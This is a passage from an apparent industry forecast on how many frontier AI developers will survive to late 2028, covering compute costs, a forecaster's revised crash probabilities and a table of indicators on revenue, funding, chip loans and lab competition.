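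The comparison of old and new chips also exaggerates the advantage. A company that uses its old chips gives up the rent it could charge for them, and Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. While chips are scarce, a lab that rents old ones pays the market price, which can be far above the cost of running them.

Matsuoka gave the crash more weight partly because businesses had begun to limit their AI use in the spring. That evidence covered only weeks, and Matsuoka wants two quarters of data before drawing a firm conclusion. The first quarter was mixed, with rapid growth at Anthropic and a stall soon afterwards at OpenAI. The probabilities are personal judgements, and the probability of a crash rose from 15% to 30% during revisions, then fell to 25%. Matsuoka also discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped build the models and write the drafts, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT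 reviewed them, although the study covers both companies.

### What should change the forecast

Three companies are clearly at the frontier and two more are close, so three to five developers is a reasonable starting forecast for the end of 2028. The same few labs have led for two years, both leading independents could survive a year without new money, and the young labs probably need more than two years to catch up. OpenAI's fundraising could change the number soonest, because it has the largest known losses of any frontier lab and no parent company to cover them.

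| Indicator | Latest figure | Raise the forecast if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue compared with computing costs | Anthropic's revenue is growing faster than its costs, while OpenAI's was flat in October and November | a third independent lab pays for its computing from sales | only one lab's revenue keeps up |
| OpenAI's access to money | $11 billion of a $20 billion round received by early December | it completes the round and lists in 2027 | it needs a rescue or cuts its computing plans sharply |
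| Chip loans without a supplier's guarantee | 8.5% on $4.5 billion for Anthropic in June | lenders offer much larger sums to several labs | lenders refuse all but the strongest borrowers |
| Delay of the best downloadable models | four months on average | it stays below three months | it approaches a year as labs block copying |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the world's computing | 15% to 20% at the end of 2025 | it stops rising while other labs get more chips | it passes 40% |
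| Young labs' results | Reflection at 30, with 54 needed for fifth place | one comes within a few months of the best | larger companies hire their founders |
| Owners who accept losses | Meta and SpaceX are still increasing their spending | they keep spending after a weak model | they rent most of their chips to competitors |
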